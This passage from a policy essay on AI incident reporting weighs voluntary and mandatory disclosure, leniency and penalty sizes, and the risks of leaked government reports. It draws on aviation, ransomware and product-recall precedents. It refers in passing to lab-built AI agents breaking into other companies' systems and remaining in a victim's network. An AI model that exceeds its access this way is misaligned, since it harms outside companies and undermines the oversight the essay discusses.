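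Bessent's objection is strongest against immunity from liability for the harm itself. A lab that pays nothing when its agent damages another company has less reason to supervise the agent. But an agency could waive a fine for a lab that reported promptly and still let the affected company sue for its losses.

### Protected voluntary reporting

Supporters of voluntary reporting worry that punishment will discourage companies from disclosing incidents. Timothy Laseter, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school, said the worst outcome would be companies hiding weaknesses because they feared automatic punishment or shutdowns (Buie-Moltz, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*). The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels generally suit near-misses and other early warnings better than formal incident reports do.

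Aviation provides the best evidence for this view. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system to pass the warning to TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the following year. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing a report. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty, even if it learns of the violation another way. The programme has collected more than two million reports.

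Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, cited aviation on 28 October when he proposed a small international trial of AI incident reporting (The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*). CAISSI is in some ways a counterpart to NASA, which takes confidential reports from pilots, since it has technical staff and no power to fine anyone. But it is closer to the White House than a recipient of confidential reports should be, and the Force it informs includes the head of the FTC.

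AI labs would also be much harder to keep anonymous than pilots, because hundreds of thousands of pilots can file reports but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Even if NASA removed Anthropic's name from a report about 20 visa applications, any competitor could guess which company filed it.

NASA's programme also doesn't offer protection for crimes or accidents, and airlines must notify accident investigators immediately after a crash. The aviation example therefore supports voluntary reporting of near-misses, but gives little support for voluntary reporting of a break-in that has already harmed someone.

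### Mandatory reporting with penalties

Many victims of ordinary cybercrime don't voluntarily report it. In July 2022, the FBI secretly got into the network of Hive, a ransomware gang. It compared the gang's victims with the reports it had received and found that only about 20% had contacted law enforcement. These companies had more reason to call than a lab whose own agent was at fault, because they were victims and the FBI could offer them decryption keys.

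A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee compliance either. Services Australia, for example, reported breaches late. In a 2023 Bitdefender survey of more than 400 IT and security professionals, 42% said someone had told them to keep quiet about a breach they knew they should report. About 30% said they had kept such a breach quiet. Bitdefender sells security products and the answers are self-reported, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

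Penalties have to be large to change the decision of a company that considers only money. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a lab $50 million in settlements, legal fees and lost business. If the lab stays silent, there is a 20% chance that somebody discovers the incident, and it then pays the $50 million plus a penalty P. Reporting is cheaper if

0.2 × (50 + P) > 50,

which means that P must be more than $200 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be large enough for any lab with a turnover above about $7 billion, provided the Commission was willing to impose it.

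Raising the chance of discovery works as well as raising the penalty. If outside auditors checked the lab's old test runs and raised that chance to 50%, a penalty of just over $50 million would be enough. Illinois's annual audits, which begin in 2028, could therefore do more to encourage reporting than its fines.

Critics reply that a company facing large penalties will let its lawyers write every report. The lawyers may meet the deadline but disclose as little as the law allows. This is a fair objection to relying on penalties alone, because an agency needs the lab's engineers to explain what happened, and a fine can't easily make them candid.

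### Leniency for prompt reporters

Most proposals combine a duty to report with incentives to do so. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) argue for both mandatory and voluntary reporting, with an independent agency to investigate. Hoefer notes that GovAI's paper on improving incident reporting recommends covering near-misses and encouraging candid, early reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes extending the EU's reporting duties to all types of incident and offering liability protection or "good faith" credit to companies that disclose near-misses.

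In the earlier example, suppose regulators promised leniency that halved the cost of reporting to $25 million, while a lab caught hiding an incident still faced the full $50 million. The penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile would fall from $200 million to $75 million. Leniency is therefore useful even to a regulator willing to punish companies, because a smaller penalty is then enough to make labs report.

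An airline that discovers it has broken a safety rule can usually avoid a fine if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out, stops the violation and fixes the cause. This policy is a closer model for AI labs than the programme for pilots, because it applies to companies and doesn't depend on anonymity.

Product recalls also combine incentives and penalties. Chris Parker, a colleague of Laseter's, notes that companies sometimes find defects that customers and regulators can't see. Once American carmakers determine that a defect affects safety, they have five working days to tell the regulator, and they can face large fines for hiding it. Australia may go further for AI, with a proposed offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

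Leniency could let a lab run its agents with poor controls, report each break-in within a day and expect forgiveness every time. The FAA limits this by refusing to waive a pilot's penalty if it has found another violation in the previous five years. An AI rule could offer full leniency once, and afterwards only if the lab had fixed the cause of the earlier incident.

The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill Representative Morgan Luttrell introduced in November, would create a board inside CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports that the board could not regulate anyone and that nobody would face liability based on its findings.

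### The risks of telling the government

Protection from lawsuits doesn't help a lab if its report leaks. In January 2024, hackers got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but it had to warn the plants that this was possible. A government collection of AI incident reports would be at least as attractive to hackers, since it would describe ways around the controls of every major lab. The leak of CISA credentials in May 2026 gives labs another reason to doubt that the government can keep their reports secret.

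Agencies can limit the damage by collecting less. A short alert contains little that would help a hacker, and investigators can read full transcripts on the lab's premises or on a computer with no internet connection. Trump's June 2026 executive order promises confidentiality when the government tests unreleased models, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Labs could ask for equally explicit confidentiality terms when they report incidents.

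A lab with weaker political connections than its competitors may also fear that officials would punish it for an incident they would forgive at another company. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration is susceptible to outside interests, and that this undermines trust in its ability to oversee AI. CyberScoop reports that industry figures and presidential advisers lobbied against an earlier draft of the June order, and that the final version cut the period of government access to new models from 90 days to at most 30.

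The November recommendation could make this worse, because it leaves each agency to decide whom to spare. Published criteria would help. Agencies could also release annual figures on how many reports they received and how many led to enforcement, without naming the companies. With so few labs, outsiders might still guess some names, but they could see whether the government generally kept its promises to companies that reported promptly.

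Secrecy can also harm people outside the lab. If courts can't see a report and the public can't request it, a company like Tarn might never learn how long an agent had been in its systems. A writer in Independent Australia warns that a public incident register would become a public-relations exercise if it revealed nothing meaningful. The writer also argues that organisations that report promptly and fix the problem should get credit, and should be treated differently from those that suppress evidence.

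A government could limit legal protection to labs that send the victim the relevant logs within a few days and publish a summary once the victim has fixed its systems. Air-crash investigators already separate public facts from legal blame. They publish their reports, and crash victims' families can use the underlying facts in a damages claim, but American courts can't admit the investigators' conclusions.
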